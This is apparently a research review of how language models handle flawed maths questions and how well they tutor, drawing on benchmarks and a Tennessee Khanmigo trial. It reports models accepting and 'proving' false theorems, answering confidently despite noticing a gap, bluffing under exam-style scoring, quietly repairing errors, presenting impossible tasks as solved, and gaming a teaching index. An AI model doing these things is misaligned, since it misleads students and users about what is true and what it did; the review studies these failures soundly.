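| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.3% | 44.0% | 15.4% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
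| o3-mini | 93.0% | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 57.0% | 16.0% | 15.4% |

The last four are reasoning models, trained to write out many intermediate steps before answering. The extra steps often didn't expose the gap. DeepSeek R1 failed to flag five out of six GSM8K problems with a missing number, even though it wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on them, compared with 1,226 on the intact versions. GPT-4o did better while writing about 200 tokens either way. It declined only 0.5% of the intact problems, so its better result didn't come from rejecting problems indiscriminately.

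Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack genuine critical thinking. That is too broad, since o1 is a reasoning model and did better than GPT-4o on all three sets. Comparing models from different companies also mixes the effect of reasoning training with the effects of their other differences. The one cleaner comparison in the table is between Qwen2.5-32B and s1.1, which researchers made by giving Qwen2.5-32B further training in reasoning. The original model detected missing numbers 44.0% of the time, and s1.1 detected them 16.0% of the time.

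*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of comparison with far more questions, over 35,000 from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, unknown answers or missing context. Some are GSM8K problems with everything before the final question removed. A model counts as abstaining if, instead of answering directly, it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what makes the question unanswerable.

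The researchers tested 20 models, including two reasoning models and the models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even though it made the models more accurate on answerable ones. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects the training focused on. When the researchers let s1.1 reason longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention did not improve on GSM8K and got worse on another set of word problems. For o1, more reasoning had mixed effects.

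The AI judge that classified the responses agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The direction is easier to trust because another experiment also found a drop. Tülu 3 is a family of open models with a version released from each stage of training. Abstention fell at the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, much as one would expect when a lucky guess can earn a reward but abstaining earns none.

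On the GSM8K questions with missing context, however, more accurate models tended to abstain more often. The harm to noticing gaps therefore seems to come from a particular way of training rather than from mathematical ability.

In many of the failures, the model notices the problem but doesn't act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning text often expressed doubt but the final answer was still definite, so a student who read only the answer would not see the doubt. Fan and colleagues saw models identify the missing premise early on, then continue for thousands of tokens, rereading the question and guessing at what the user meant. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but don't decline the unsolvable ones.

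### False theorems

A language model asked to prove a false statement should contradict the user, but models often go along with the request, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) measures this tendency with 504 false statements adapted from 2025 mathematics contest problems. An AI model altered each problem using the official solution, and an IMO medallist on the team revised the results and discarded any that were meaningless or too easily recognised as false. For example, one contest problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that all its roots are real.

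All ten models claimed to prove many of the false statements. GPT-5 did so least often, at 29.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 most often, at 70.2%. The responses were sorted by an AI judge that agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

GPT-5 also solved the largest share of the original problems (58.2%), and across the ten models, those that solved more tended to accept fewer false statements (a correlation of −0.62). This is some evidence that more capable models are also better at reflection, as they largely are at robustness. But with only ten models, the data are compatible with anything from a very strong link to none. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the third-highest score on the original problems but accepted false statements most often.

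Only some of these failures happened because the mathematics was too hard for the model. GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false versions of proof problems it could not solve in their original form, but it also accepted 21.5% of the false versions of problems it could solve.

Petrov and colleagues also tested whether models accept false claims presented as their own. They asked a model to invent a theorem, replaced its response with a false theorem from their set, and then asked it to prove that theorem. Models accepted false statements up to 15.6 percentage points more often in this set-up. When Qwen3-4B, a small open model, repeatedly verified and revised its own solutions, it still accepted 43.1% of false statements, down from 55.6%.

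### Whether newer models do better

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) extends the idea to research mathematics. It takes statements from the abstracts of papers posted between February and April 2026, alters them so that they are false if the paper is right, and asks models to prove the 87 altered statements. A model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it, even if it doesn't find a refutation. The table compares the pass rates with the same models' scores on ordinary tests.

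| Model | Final-answer problems | 2026 USA Math Olympiad | Doesn't claim to prove a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect Olympiad proofs but claimed to have proved 62% of the false statements. This gap is much larger than any in the robustness results. Scores are still of some use as a guide, since the correlation between the first and last columns is about 0.76 across the seven models with published results. But it drops to about 0.47 without GPT-5.5, and a model can score around 80% on final-answer problems while accepting nearly every false claim.

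The 34-point jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows how quickly this can change, and it is far too large to be chance, even with only 87 statements. Other 2026 results are less encouraging. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark by 64 mathematicians, includes ill-posed research problems on which a model should stop and say that something is wrong. No model tested did this more than half the time. Those tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

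More recently, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reported that a model can recognise that a task is impossible and still present it as solved. The study covered 2026 models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, though not every one of them necessarily behaved this way.

Results have therefore changed with newer models, but unevenly. The results on GSM8K questions with missing numbers come from early 2025, so DeepSeek R1's 16.5% shouldn't be taken as typical of models today.

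### Confidence as a warning sign

A model that answers every question could still be safe to use if it expressed doubt whenever it was likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a general study of overconfidence, finds that a model's wording is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so about three in four errors came without warning. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, and so were 40.2% of the unhedged ones. Someone using hedging to tell a randomly chosen wrong answer from a randomly chosen correct one would succeed about 56% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

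Models answer more cautiously when told the penalty for errors, but they still answer too many questions. Kalai and colleagues repeated the SimpleQA test with the scoring rule included in each question. As the penalty rose, all four models declined more often. At penalties equivalent to three and nine points, however, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

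These questions test recall of facts. A model might judge its own mathematics better because it can check the working, but the limited evidence in *BrokenMath* is not promising. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models produce 16 responses to each false theorem and state their confidence in each response. Choosing the most confident response didn't help, while choosing the least confident one reduced acceptance of false statements by 6.4 points for the larger model and made little or no difference for the smaller one.

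A buyer who wants a model that admits ignorance can't rely on a test of whether it challenges false theorems. GPT-5.5 was by far the best at resisting false research claims, but when it lacked the answer to a factual question, it gave a wrong one instead of declining 86% of the time, according to figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported by the blog Live in the Future. The rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The three companies' models ranked in the opposite order on the false claims, although the two tests used different versions of Claude.

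### How much an instruction can fix

If models accept flawed questions because nobody has asked them to check, asking them to do so in the prompt should remove much of the problem. Both of the large 2025 studies support this. When Petrov and colleagues told models to validate the problem before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of accepting false theorems fell by 34.1 percentage points to about 36%, moving it from among the worst models to among the best. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's question) describing situations in which a model shouldn't answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, without becoming noticeably more likely to decline good questions.

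AI can also find flaws in much more advanced questions when asked to look for them. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged widespread errors, and *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that a human review then led to the corrected version. It isn't clear how many of the individual flags were correct, but the AI-assisted review did uncover a real problem that ordinary testing had missed.

So much of the failure comes from the models' default behavior rather than an inability. The instruction didn't eliminate the failure for any model, though, and the car-wash experiments showed that a prompt can stop working inside a commercial product or cause false alarms. A school can add such an instruction to its tutoring software and test the result, but a child using a chatbot at home is unlikely to add one, especially to a question that seems fine to the child.

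### Exam habits and helpful repairs

Fan and colleagues write that people are often not misled by questions with missing premises, but the French schoolchildren who worked out the captain's age were. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in written exams, and argue that models always behave as if they were taking one.

Some of their later evidence fits this comparison. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini scored slightly lower than the older o4-mini because it often declined to answer, while o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Once the questions stated that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini guessed more and overtook o4-mini. A model's willingness to guess depends partly on the rules it is given, so a senseless answer is weak evidence that it can't recognise nonsense. But this explanation doesn't make the behaviour any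 safer. Someone who asks a chatbot for help usually wants to know if the question is wrong, and would expect a person to mention it.

A refusal isn't always the best response either. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) names two alternatives in its title: asking for the missing information and giving an answer that depends on it. One of its problems asks how many questions Olivia got right in a ten-question contest, where a correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Suppose the problem doesn't give her score. If she answered every question, a model could reply that the number is her score plus 20, divided by 7, so a score of 29 would mean 7 correct answers. This is more useful than "I can't answer", and it makes clear that the score is missing.

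The evidence supports this objection only when the model's answer identifies the change. Much of the improvement from telling the model to check the problem came from silent repairs, in which it solved the problem the user presumably meant without mentioning the mistake. Petrov and colleagues count a silent repair as a success, though they consider an explicit correction more appropriate. A silent repair may suit a mathematician who has made a typing error, but a student who believes the false statement could go on believing it, now with a proof that seems to support it.

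When a question lacks necessary context, models that answer anyway appear to rarely acknowledge the gap. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models attempted 471 answers to such questions, and only 27 of those answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Of the attempted answers, 52% were wrong. The 471 exclude cases where models asked for clarification, which they sometimes did.

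## Teaching skill: solving a problem versus helping a student solve it

After a model detects a mistake in a student's working, it still has to produce a reply that helps the student. The most useful reply depends on what the student is thinking, even though the solution to the problem is the same for everyone.

### What a tutor does beyond solving

Maya eats half a pizza and her brother eats a third of it. How much is left? A student writes two lines:

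- 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5
- 1 − 2/5 = 3/5

A correct solution converts both fractions to sixths. Maya and her brother ate 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6, so 1/6 is left. This earns full marks on a test like GSM8K. A student who copies it finishes the homework but may well add the next two fractions the old way.

A tutor starts from the student's working and looks for the first wrong step. Here that is the first line, where the student added the numerators and then the denominators. In the second line, the student subtracted correctly but used the wrong number from the first, so that line needs no correction of its own.

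The tutor then has to work out why the student did this, and several explanations fit. The student may treat a fraction as two separate whole numbers. They may have borrowed the rule for multiplying fractions, where working straight across the top and bottom is correct. Or they may be thinking of something like penalty kicks, since a player who scores 1 out of 2 and then 1 out of 3 has scored 2 out of 5. A student thinking of penalty kicks needs to see that both fractions are shares of one pizza, but pointing that out won't help a student who has mixed up two rules.

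A useful reply might be, "Your subtraction is fine. Look at the first line again. Maya alone ate half the pizza. Is 2/5 more or less than a half?" Since 2/5 is less, the student can see that something went wrong but still has to solve the problem. If they can't compare the two fractions, the tutor might draw a pizza cut into six slices. "OK, I get it" is poor evidence of understanding, so the tutor should then check by asking for 1/4 + 2/3, where the student's old method gives 3/7 and the right one gives 11/12.

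The tutor's reply contains no final answer, so GSM8K's grader would mark it wrong.

### Finding the error and the reason for it

Finding the wrong step is the easiest part of tutoring to test, because it has a right answer. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 800 problems from GSM8K and MATH. Each model had to solve every problem and then, in a separate task, read a worked solution to it and name the first wrong step or report that there was none.

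GPT-5 solved 97.4% of the GSM8K problems but assessed only 49.3% of the solutions correctly. It assessed 50.2% correctly when it had solved the problem itself, and 16.1% when it hadn't. On MATH, those two figures were 70.5% and 24.6%, and GPT-4 showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that being able to solve a problem helps a model assess solutions to it but doesn't guarantee a correct assessment.

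The first half of that conclusion is less well supported than it appears. On GSM8K, GPT-5 correctly assessed 97.1% of the error-free solutions but only 4.8% of the faulty ones, so its assessment score for any group of problems depends almost entirely on the share of solutions that were error-free. Problems that are hard for GPT-5 probably came with more faulty solutions, and that alone could produce the gap, even if solving a problem did not help a model assess it. The study acknowledges that shared difficulty may have influenced both results.

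The 4.8% is also questionable because the answer key numbers the steps from zero. In one example, GPT-4 correctly explained that a solution had swapped the signs of sine and cosine, but it got no credit because it placed the mistake in step 3 instead of step 2. If the models often counted from one, as people do, the grader will have rejected many correct diagnoses. The older GPT-4o scored 78.3 out of 100 on a similar task in KMP-Bench, a tutoring benchmark introduced in *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

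Individual cases are better evidence that a model can solve a problem but fail to assess a solution to it, or the reverse. GPT-4 solved a problem about someone's good and bad days, but it placed the first error in a faulty solution three steps too late, which a mismatch in step numbering can't fully explain. It also failed a problem about hours of yoga and meditation but correctly judged a sound solution to it.

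A tutor that finds the right step may still fail to identify why the student went wrong. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five small open-weight models could match student errors to a list of 55 misconceptions. The best model chose correctly 54.5% of the time. Mistral-7B was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones in a mixed set, but the worst at identifying the misconception, with at most 25.5% correct.

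In that mixed set, the models were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read the whole conversation instead of only the student's last message. They called more answers wrong, and the share of correct answers they recognised fell from 44% to 20%, so they would often have told a student with the right answer that it was wrong. These figures don't indicate how frontier models would perform, because those are much stronger than the five tested, but the results show that detecting an error and diagnosing it need separate tests.

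### How tutoring benchmarks work

How much a tutor should reveal has no single right answer, so an exact-match grader can't score it. Tutoring benchmarks usually show a model part of a conversation or a page of a student's work and have it write the tutor's next reply. A second AI model then grades the reply.

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) combined seven tasks in *MathTutorBench*, from solving GSM8K problems to replying to a student who has made a mistake. To grade the replies, they trained a small language model on pairs of better and worse ones. It learned to rank guiding questions and hints above replies that give away part of the solution. On 482 test examples, it ranked an expert teacher's reply above a novice's 84% of the time. A model's tutoring score is the share of its replies that this grader ranks above a human teacher's.

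KMP-Bench contains 4,600 AI-written tutoring conversations covering kindergarten to eighth grade. Each test gives the model a conversation that stops just before the tutor speaks, along with information about the student, the learning goal and the teaching principle to apply, such as questioning or feedback. Gemini 2.0 Flash compares the model's reply with the original one on four general criteria and three for each relevant principle. The score is based on the share of criteria on which the model's reply is judged better.

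MMTutorBench, from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), contains 770 problems from mathematics videos on YouTube, each stopped at a step where students often struggle. The model receives an image of the handwritten working and has to explain the key idea, name the operation that follows from it and carry out only the next step. An AI grader awards one point for each of these three parts and one each for brevity, coherence and staying within the current step, for a maximum of six.

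These rubrics set different standards for good tutoring. A tutor who converts 1/2 and 1/3 to sixths for the student would earn a point on MMTutorBench for carrying out the next step. On MathTutorBench, the same reply would probably lose to a teacher's question because it gives away part of the solution.

### Rankings by solving and by tutoring

MathTutorBench and KMP-Bench each measure both solving and tutoring, so the two skills can be compared directly. The table shows some of their results, which are comparable only within each benchmark.

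| Benchmark | Model | Solving | Tutoring replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathTutorBench | LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 94% | 64% |
| MathTutorBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 63% |
| MathTutorBench | GPT-4o | 90% | 50% |
| MathTutorBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 6% |
| MathTutorBench | Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 64% |
| KMP-Bench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.2% | 41.1% |
| KMP-Bench | GPT-4o | 84.1% | 48.2% |
| KMP-Bench | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 83.2% | 30.8% |
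| KMP-Bench | Qwen2.5-72B | 82.2% | 58.3% |
| KMP-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0% | 54.7% |

In the cleanest comparison, between the two 72B Qwen models, the version specialised for mathematics solves slightly more problems than the general one but does far worse as a tutor. Across the seven general-purpose and mathematics models with KMP-Bench scores for both solving and tutoring, the rank correlation between the two is about zero. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the correlation is much weaker than the close link between accuracy and robustness on easy tasks.

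Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between mathematical expertise and teaching, but their table shows that it isn't inevitable. LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which Google developed for education, came first in solving and tied for first in tutoring. The trade-off may come from how developers specialise models. Training that rewards complete solutions would probably produce a model that gives them to students.

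Some of the reversals may be due more to the scoring than to the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated most of the teaching material behind the KMP-Bench conversations, so its replies may often have tied with the originals, and a tie doesn't count as a win. On MathTutorBench, Llama-3.2-3B equalled LearnLM's tutoring score, but when a conversation included a student's wrong answer, Llama found the correct answer only 13% of the time. Its replies may have included hints and questions, as a good tutor's would, but a tutor who doesn't know the answer can easily give misleading hints.

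A tutoring score also depends on the instructions the model receives. GPT-4o's score rose from 50% to 82% when the prompt described good tutoring in detail, so its lower score reflected its default behaviour rather than the limit of its ability. Most of the other models improved little or got worse with the same prompt.

### Giving too much away

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. MMTutorBench includes somewhat newer ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 4.69 points out of 6, while GPT-5 scored 4.32, even though it had led Epoch AI's comparison on the hardest AIME problems. Almost all of the difference came from one criterion, staying within the current step, which Gemini 2.5 Pro met in 69% of its replies and GPT-5 in only 36%.

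Human experts scored 5.85 on a sample of 66 problems and stayed within the step 97% of the time. That criterion accounts for about 40% of the gap between GPT-5 and the experts. Most of the rest comes from finding the key idea and from choosing and carrying out the next operation. But the grader compares replies with what the instructor in the video did next, so it may penalise a model for choosing a different step that also works.

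Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT's Study Mode, which OpenAI built for learning. Study Mode identified the key idea more often than ordinary GPT-4o (62% against 53%) but stayed within the step less often (11% against 29%), and their total scores were about the same.

Fitting an explanation to the student was another weak point. When prompts described different kinds of student, such as an anxious beginner or a confident advanced learner, GPT-5 scored 0.72 out of 1 for identifying the key idea but only 0.30 for adapting to the student. It used much the same tone and level of detail for each.

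### Replies that approach expert quality

Other results are much more favourable. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analysed 2,444 replies to student mistakes in 296 conversations. Seven language models and an expert tutor replied in every conversation, and a novice tutor in 76 of them. Human annotators had given every reply up to two points each for identifying the mistake, locating it, offering guidance and making clear what to do next.

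The expert's replies scored above the average for the same conversations, and the novice's scored well below it. The larger models came close to the expert, although the models, including GPT-4, were already old. The expert's biggest advantage was in making the next step clear, which was also a relative weakness of GPT-4.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with MMTutorBench, where newer models fell well short of human experts, because the two studies measured different things. None of the four criteria penalises giving away the answer, which is what GPT-5 did most often on MMTutorBench. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2025), an earlier source of such ratings, used eight criteria, including whether the tutor reveals the answer. Dropping that criterion leaves a major weakness of language models out of the comparison.

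The tasks also differ. The models in the more favourable study replied to typed conversations in which a student had already made a mistake or become confused. On MMTutorBench, models had to read handwriting and work out where the student was stuck, usually without a question from the student. Adding a typed question raised every model's score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's went from 4.69 to 5.11.

The human standard also varies. An expert writing a short chat reply may leave out guidance the annotators were looking for, while the experts on MMTutorBench scored almost full marks on its rubric. So both results can be right. Models can write a single reply that annotators rate nearly as highly as an expert's, but they are much less reliable at stopping before they have done the student's work.

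A high rating for identifying a mistake doesn't mean the model understood the cause, either. Mistral 7B was among the models that did consistently well on all four criteria, but a model of the same name and size was the worst at naming misconceptions in Lee and colleagues' test. A model can point to the line where a student added the denominators without showing that it understands why the student did so.

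### Training models to tutor

If models tutor poorly because of their default behaviour, training them on good tutoring should help. Shi and colleagues trained a 7B mathematics model on about 150,000 AI-written tutoring conversations, along with general chat data. It scored 37.0% for tutoring on KMP-Bench, compared with 23.6% for the standard mathematics model of the same size. However, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.7% without this training. For a school, choosing a better starting model might matter more than choosing one marketed as a tutor.

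Assessments of SocraticLM, a model trained to teach through questions, can depend heavily on the benchmark. On MathTutorBench, a version built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 39% on tutoring, up from the base model's 6%, but its accuracy at solving problems fell from 88% to 73%. It also became very poor at judging whether a student's solution was correct. On KMP-Bench, SocraticLM scored 18.5%, below Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 23.6%, though this may have been a different version of SocraticLM.

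Training directly on a measure of teaching quality can backfire. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) created an index that scores lesson plans in several subjects from −1 to +1. Each plan is a sequence of five activities, and the index rates the choices in it, such as how much support to give, by how well they suit the learner described. They trained an open-weight model to correct the plans on which a leading AI tutor had scored worst.

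The average index for these cases rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but when 31 trained educators rated the plans without knowing which were which, the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The index scores each choice separately and averages the results, so a plan gets the highest score by repeating the best choice in every activity, which the trained model did in every case. The educators noticed the repetition, since a learner who is making progress should need less support in the fifth activity than in the first.

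A benchmark can therefore be reasonable for comparing existing tutors but become misleading once developers train models to do well on it. Most people would notice that five identical activities don't make a good lesson, but they could miss a less obvious shortcut.

### Simulated students and AI graders

Recruiting real students is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the student. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a misconception, had an AI tutor talk to it for five turns, and then tested it on a new problem. Without tutoring, it solved only 6.6% of the problems, so it did act out the misconception.

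The diagnosis given to the tutors made no detectable difference, however. The simulated student solved 76.6% of the new problems when tutors received the correct diagnosis, 80.8% when they received a deliberately wrong one, and 78.5% when they received none. The small models acting as tutors may not have used the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have recovered after any sensible conversation. If the second explanation is right, a simulated student can't show whether a tutor understands what a child is thinking.

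The choice of grader mattered far more. For one set of 2,250 conversations, a program that looked for the exact final answer put the simulated students' success rate at 42.1%, while an AI grader that also gave credit for correct reasoning put it at 81.3%. In a sample of 100 clear conversations, people judged 88% successful, close to the AI grader's 89% and well above the 52% from exact matching. For judging whether a student has understood, an AI grader can be better than the automatic grading that mathematics benchmarks normally use.

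Teaching quality is harder to judge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with experience of tutoring mathematics rated replies that an AI model had also graded. The AI's grades matched theirs more closely on how caring a reply was (a correlation of 0.79) than on how useful it was (0.54). On MMTutorBench, the AI grader's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those of human experts. Two AI graders agreed almost perfectly with each other on that benchmark, but this doesn't show that they were accurate, since both could overlook the same faults.

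Shi and colleagues found that their AI grader agreed with people on 89.8% of criteria across 300 replies, which is good enough to separate strong tutors from weak ones but not to rank the leaders. The AI grader put DeepSeek-V3 just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these replies, while people put Claude just ahead. An AI grader may also favour its own writing. This is a risk in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), which compares small tutoring models with GPT-5 and uses GPT-5 as one of its two graders. The study does, sensibly, check for factual errors before grading the teaching.

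Human raters can respond to style too. In Abdulsalam and Aroyehun's analysis, replies with a more varied vocabulary received higher ratings, and this link was about as strong as the link between ratings and challenging the student to reconsider an answer. Varied wording may come with fuller explanations, but it could also simply impress the annotators. However, politer replies scored slightly lower, and longer ones scored no higher once the analysis accounted for other features.

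Most of these tests also stop after one reply, so the tutor never has to deal with the effects of its earlier hints. Yang and colleagues let GPT-5 continue for several turns. Between the second and third turns, it became slightly better at identifying the key idea, but the share of replies that stayed within the current step fell from 18% to 9%. That share fell to zero when the student asked for a deeper justification, so a student who keeps asking why would be the most likely to receive the whole solution.

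### Whether tutoring scores predict learning

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) separates two questions: whether a change to an AI tutor alters the help students get, and whether that help improves learning. Tutoring benchmarks address only the first question. None of the studies that introduced MathTutorBench, KMP-Bench and MMTutorBench compares benchmark scores with how much real students learn. Macina and colleagues intend MathTutorBench as a quick way to choose which models to try with students, not as a replacement for those trials.

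Studies of AI tutoring often evaluate the teaching without reporting what the student achieves afterwards. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 reported any later outcome, such as a student's performance on a task. Only nine covered the whole process of estimating what a student knows, using that estimate to choose help, and reporting an outcome.

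*Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance* (Dong and Buchakjian-Tweedy, 2026) used features of students' chats with an AI tutor to predict their assignment scores in a university course on artificial intelligence. The predictions were barely more accurate than guessing the median score every time. Their average error was 3.02 points, compared with 3.14 for the median, and the difference could be chance. But 91% of the students scored above 90, so the assignments, much like a saturated benchmark, left little variation to predict.

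*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) collected both kinds of evidence on the same AI tutors, using questions like those on the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants. Expert tutors compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems, and students took tests before and after an hour of tutoring. In the mathematics section, students disputed fewer of the answers to practice problems from the models whose problems the experts preferred (a correlation of 0.71). The experts' preferences may be a weaker guide to how much students learn. The experts tended to prefer Anthropic's models, but among the strongest quarter of mathematics students, four of the five tutors whose students gained the most on average were Gemini models, though the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

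## Classroom readiness: what trials with students have found

Tutoring has worked if the student can solve the next problem alone. Tutoring benchmarks measure only the quality of the help a student gets. To find out whether the student learned anything, researchers need to test the student afterwards without the AI and compare the results with those of students who had some other kind of help.

### Assisted performance and learning

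Suppose the student who added 1/2 and 1/3 to get 2/5 now gets 19 of 20 fraction problems right with a chatbot open. Either the student now understands fractions or the chatbot did most of the work. Another 20 problems a week later, with the chatbot closed, would help show which, because that score would measure learning rather than assisted performance.

Students improve over a school year without any AI, so a higher score at the end of the year doesn't by itself show that an AI tutor helped. Comparing students who use the tutor with those who don't can also mislead, because the users may be more motivated, or their teachers may have directed them to it because they were struggling. A randomised trial assigns the tutor by lottery, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, and a large enough difference in later scores is probably due to the tutor.

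Researchers usually report that difference in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to the 54th percentile. According to Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026), human tutoring programmes raise scores by about 0.3 SD on average, which would move the same student to the 62nd percentile.

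In the best-known early experiment on learning from a chatbot, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics with GPT-4. As Oreopoulos and Low recount, students with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but did worse on exams without AI. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Unrestricted GPT-4 would have seemed good for learning if only practice scores had been considered.

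Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed 20 studies that could establish cause and effect. Students' mathematics practice, programming projects and writing improved while they had access to AI, but results were mixed when they worked without it.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest experiment on an AI tutor in public schools. It took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years from 2024 to 2026. Students who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes in small groups. In each school, a lottery picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, a non-profit website with exercises and videos. Students could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khan Academy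 launched Khanmigo in 2023 after getting early access to GPT-4, and designed it to give hints and ask questions instead of giving answers.

The remaining grades continued their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and practice software without conversational AI. Fourteen of the 18 schools used such software in at least some of these sessions.

All students took MAP, a mathematics test that the district gives three times a year. Students in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than those in the other grades. The estimate was 0.02 SD for the first year and 0.08 SD for the second, but the difference between the years could be chance. The combined estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.13 SD. A separate analysis with more observations looked at gains within each term and found a statistically significant effect of 1.3 national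 percentile ranks per term.

The trial can't isolate what the AI added to these gains, because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low instead compared the gain per hour of practice with that in an earlier, non-randomised study of Khan Academy without AI. Students in the trial gained 0.0072 SD per hour. The earlier study found 0.0047 SD on average and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the test results can be explained without the AI tutor.

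That reading is fair, but the trial's per-hour figure has a standard error of 0.0040, so Khanmigo may still have made a useful contribution. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reported more firmly that Khanmigo did not improve performance beyond Khan Academy practice alone, but the trial would have needed a third group to establish that.

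Usage records are better evidence that Khanmigo contributed little. For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students to about 100,000 exercise sessions. Although 96% of the students tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student messaged it in only 14% of sessions, and in 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. The table shows what students sent.

| Type of message | Share |
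|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Khanmigo's questions invite short answers, so these aren't necessarily a bad sign. Other messages show that some students wanted to be finished. One asked for the answer, saying there was no point in redoing a question they had already got wrong.

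Within the Khanmigo grades, students who mastered more skills gained more on the test. Students who chatted more also gained slightly more, but this link disappeared once the analysis accounted for skills mastered. Oreopoulos and Low take this as a sign that the gains came from practice rather than chatting. However, if chatting helps students master skills, adjusting for mastered skills would hide its benefit. The low use of the chat is stronger evidence for their view, because a tutor can't help much if students rarely talk to it.

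### Khan Academy's reading of the trial

Khan Academy didn't design or run the trial. Its founder, Sal Khan, argues in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the headline averages of 0.06 and 0.08 SD understate the benefit, and he prefers 0.14 SD. The averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions and so no longer used the programme. By the final term, about 40% had left.

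Oreopoulos and Low do report 0.14 SD, as the implied effect of a full second year in the programme. They divided the average effect, 0.084 SD, by the share of the year that assigned students had spent in the remedial sessions, about 0.61. Khan instead describes the figure as the result of isolating the students who stayed all year. The calculation assumes that students got nothing from the programme once they had left. If they kept some of the benefit, the true effect of taking part is smaller than 0.14 SD. Comparing only the students who stayed would have been worse, because students left when their scores rose, and the comparison would have excluded many of those the programme had helped most.

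Khan's point about the comparison group is stronger. Most of the schools already used other software, so the trial measured the gain over the district's existing tools, which is the figure a district needs when it decides what to buy. A gain of 0.06 SD could be well worth the licence fee of about $15 per student per year, since intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

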